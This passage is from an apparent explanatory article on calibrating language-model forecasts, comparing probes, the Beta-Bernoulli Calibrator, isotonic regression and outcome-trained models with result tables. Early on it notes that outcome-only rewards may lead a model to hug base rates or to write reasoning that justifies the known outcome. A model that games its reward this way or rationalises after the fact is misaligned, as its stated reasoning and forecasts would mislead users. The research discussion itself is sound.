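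Trust in such a model has to rest on its record on questions that come after the training period and resemble the ones the user cares about. That record also has to include a measure of discrimination, because a model can get a fairly good reward by staying close to the base rate. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage this in some training set-ups. It also warns that training on a single outcome may teach a model to write reasoning that justifies what happened instead of weighing what was known beforehand.

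Developers can also use outcomes to train a separate component that estimates the probability from the model's internal activity, or from the model's stated probability and the text of the question.

### Reading a forecast from internal activity

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe condenses the activations from one layer into a fixed number of values, multiplies each by a fitted weight and converts the sum into a probability. The model itself doesn't change. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* fitted probes to predict whether EF-8B's answers had turned out to be right, trying all 36 layers and three ways of condensing the activations.

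EF-8B answers open questions, such as where a court hearing will take place, and states the chance that its answer is right. A plain Brier reward would fail because a model could give absurd answers with 0% confidence and score perfectly. The instructions in EF-8B's training data describe a score of −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated chance. If an answer has a chance c of being right, stating p = c gives the highest expected score, c² − 1. This score rises with c, so the best policy is to choose the most likely answer and state its true chance of being right.

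For EF-8B, the probe improved calibration but not discrimination, and a recalibration map might have done the same. Probes given only the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, so most of the signal seems to come from the question's difficulty.

The probes added more for two general models not trained for this task. The team fitted probes to 11,835 answers from each model and tested them on 2,960 others.

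| Model | Stated ECE | Probe ECE | Stated AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

Some of the reasoning contained a draft answer or probability that the probe could read. After the team removed those cases, the gain in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air but only 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where it could be due to chance. The probes' better calibration is less surprising, because they learned from thousands of outcomes, while the stated probabilities were uncorrected.

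A test on competition maths, where the answers are fixed, compared the probe with recalibrated confidence, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe was better at finding wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative. But isotonic regression on the stated confidence gave slightly more accurate error rates, with an ECE of 0.125 compared with 0.143 for the probe.

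Probes can also lose calibration on unfamiliar questions. EF-8B's probe had an ECE of 0.044 on the main test set but 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage. The model's stated probabilities were worse on those questions, with an ECE of 0.178. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which most users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

### The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

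Dai and colleagues built a calibrator that works with any model because it needs only the question and the model's stated probability. The calibrator is a small language model, with one billion parameters, that produces a corrected forecast from these two inputs. Because it reads the question, it can correct the same stated probability differently for different questions, unlike Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

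The calibrator outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. In the simplest version, this is a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the forecast, and its width shows the uncertainty in that forecast. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. The final version mixes five Beta distributions, so it can represent opinions that cluster around different probabilities.

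Outcomes alone can't teach the calibrator how wide the distribution should be. Two distributions of different widths can both imply a 60% chance of the event, and they then receive the same log loss whether or not it happens. The team therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and the spread of prices on Polymarket while the market was open. The calibrator doesn't need human forecasts after training.

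The team trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on the same 1,614 later questions as Platt scaling and isotonic regression. For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for either method. It also raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742 and lowered ECE from 0.104 to 0.027. Training on outcomes alone gave a Brier score of 0.128 and an AUROC of 0.732, so adding human forecasts to the training helped modestly.

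These scores are less impressive given that 83% of the test events did not happen. A constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.141, better than Claude's original forecasts. The calibrator scored 0.140 when given only the question, without a forecast. Its AUROC in that setting was 0.650, about the same as the 0.655 for the stated probabilities of Llama-3.3-70B, a model 70 times as large. The calibrator probably learned which kinds of questions usually resolve "no".

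The quality of the human forecasts matters a lot. When the team moved all of them halfway towards 50% before training, the calibrator's Brier score for Claude worsened from 0.126 to 0.157. With undistorted forecasts, training on human forecasts alone worked as well as training on both. But the Polymarket prices run until the market closes, when traders often nearly know the outcome, so these "human" forecasts already include much of the information about it.

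### Training compared with an external map

The same paper lets readers compare corrected models with models that other teams trained on outcomes. Future-as-a-label-32B was trained from Qwen3-32B, and OpenForecaster-8B from Qwen3-8B. The table shows results on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a source not used to fit the corrections.

| Forecast | Brier score | AUROC | Brier score on Kalshi | AUROC on Kalshi | ECE on Kalshi |
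|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B as stated | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.238 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.244 | 0.651 | 0.141 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 0.677 | 0.258 | 0.638 | 0.159 |
| With the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.228 | 0.658 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B as stated | 0.185 | 0.633 | 0.258 | 0.609 | 0.116 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.638 | 0.258 | 0.608 | 0.152 |
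| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.663 | 0.244 | 0.632 | 0.093 |
| With the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.137 | 0.673 | 0.235 | 0.620 | 0.061 |

On the familiar sources, training improved discrimination and isotonic regression did not, but isotonic regression still matched the trained 32B model's Brier score and beat the trained 8B model's. Averaging ten runs of the untrained Qwen3-32B also improved discrimination, giving an AUROC of 0.700, higher than that of a single forecast from the trained version.

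On Kalshi, isotonic regression and Platt scaling both made calibration worse. They probably lowered forecasts too much, because they were fitted to data from sources where most events don't happen. Training didn't reliably help either. OpenForecaster-8B did better on Kalshi than its untrained starting point, but Future-as-a-label-32B did worse than its own starting point and worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator improved calibration for both models, perhaps because it can adapt its correction to the wording of the question.

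In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, a version of the Ibis0 classifier trained on two of the paper's three fields of biology stayed roughly calibrated on the third, but was much worse at ranking the hypotheses. By the paper's measure, it kept 70% of the full model's Brier performance on drug hypotheses but only 26% on hypotheses about genetic variants. The calibration may have transferred only because exactly half of the hypotheses in every field were true.

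A trained model can also be well calibrated overall and still react incorrectly to new evidence. The full Ibis0 classifier had the best Brier score in the study, but each new experimental result moved its log-odds about 2.4 times as far as the outcomes justified. Someone who follows a forecast as news arrives should test the size of its changes as well as its final values.

The methods need very different amounts of data and computing power. Platt scaling fits two numbers on an ordinary computer and works with any model that states a probability. It needs only a few hundred outcomes if the errors are large. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator needed thousands of questions and one graphics processor. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model on at least 10,000 questions using eight processors. The biology study used 96,000 training cases and a cluster of machines. Developers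 also need access to the model's weights, and they have to repeat the work when a better base model appears. Market prices could provide a reward before events resolve, but a model trained on them may also learn the market's mistakes.

None of these comparisons shows whether training is worth the computation it takes, because the methods learned from different data. Future-as-a-label-32B learned from 5,120 questions based on news articles, and OpenForecaster-8B learned mostly from generated questions with open answers. The maps and the calibrator learned from the same two sites that supplied the main test. In August 2026, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* called for a comparison between training and an external calibrator with the same data, base model and computing budget. Without such a comparison, researchers might credit training with a gain that a correction needing less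 computation could have produced.

The biology study, published in October, comes closer because it used one base model for both approaches. Training improved Qwen3's Brier score more than Platt scaling did, but training used 32,000 cases per field and Platt scaling used only 1,000. More cases would hardly have helped Platt scaling, because training's remaining advantage came mainly from better discrimination, which Platt scaling can't provide because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. A calibrator that takes the evidence as input might improve discrimination, but the study didn't test one.
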